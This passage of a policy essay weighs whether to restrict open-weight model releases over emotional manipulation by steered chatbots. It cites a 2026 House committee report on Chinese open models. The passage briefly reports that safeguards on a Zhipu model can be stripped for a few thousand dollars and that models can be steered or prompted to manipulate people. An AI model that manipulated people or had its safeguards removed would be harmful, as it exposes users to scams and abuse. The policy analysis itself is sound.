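Some people conclude that governments should regulate the release of weights, because the developer is the last party governments can easily find before a model reaches a scammer. Governments could require tests for manipulation before release, delay the release of models that fail, or make developers pay for foreseeable harm. A company that gains goodwill and market share from releasing a model suffers little of the harm when people misuse it, so the company may take more risk than the public would accept.

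The House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, published with the House Select Committee on China, supports part of this argument. It warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and built into other products without any sign of its origin. It also says users can strip the safeguards from a leading model by Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) for a few thousand dollars in compute.

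However, the report is poor evidence about emotional manipulation because its findings concern adoption, economic dependence, the copying of American models and security. Its most alarming example is a model that can build complete cyberattacks. It recommends building American alternatives and finding out which models companies are running. Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The recommendations and the bill focus more on who makes the models than on whether anyone should publish weights.

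The main argument against restricting weights because of steering is that it would come too late, since people all over the world already have copies of models that are easy to steer. A limit on new releases would leave those copies in use, and a limit in one country would push users towards models from another. Restrictions would also hurt lawful users. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes American companies using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Researchers would lose access too. Restrictions would also remove little of the danger, because a prompt can do most of what a steering vector can.

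The dispute therefore depends on whether new open models will manipulate people much better than those already in circulation. If they will, testing them before release could prevent harm that no later rule could undo. Developers of the largest models could run such tests at modest cost, but they would also need to test fine-tuned or steered versions, since abusers would use those. Requiring these tests seems reasonable even on present evidence. A ban on publishing weights would need much stronger grounds, which are more likely to come from the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons than from a chatbot's emotional tone.
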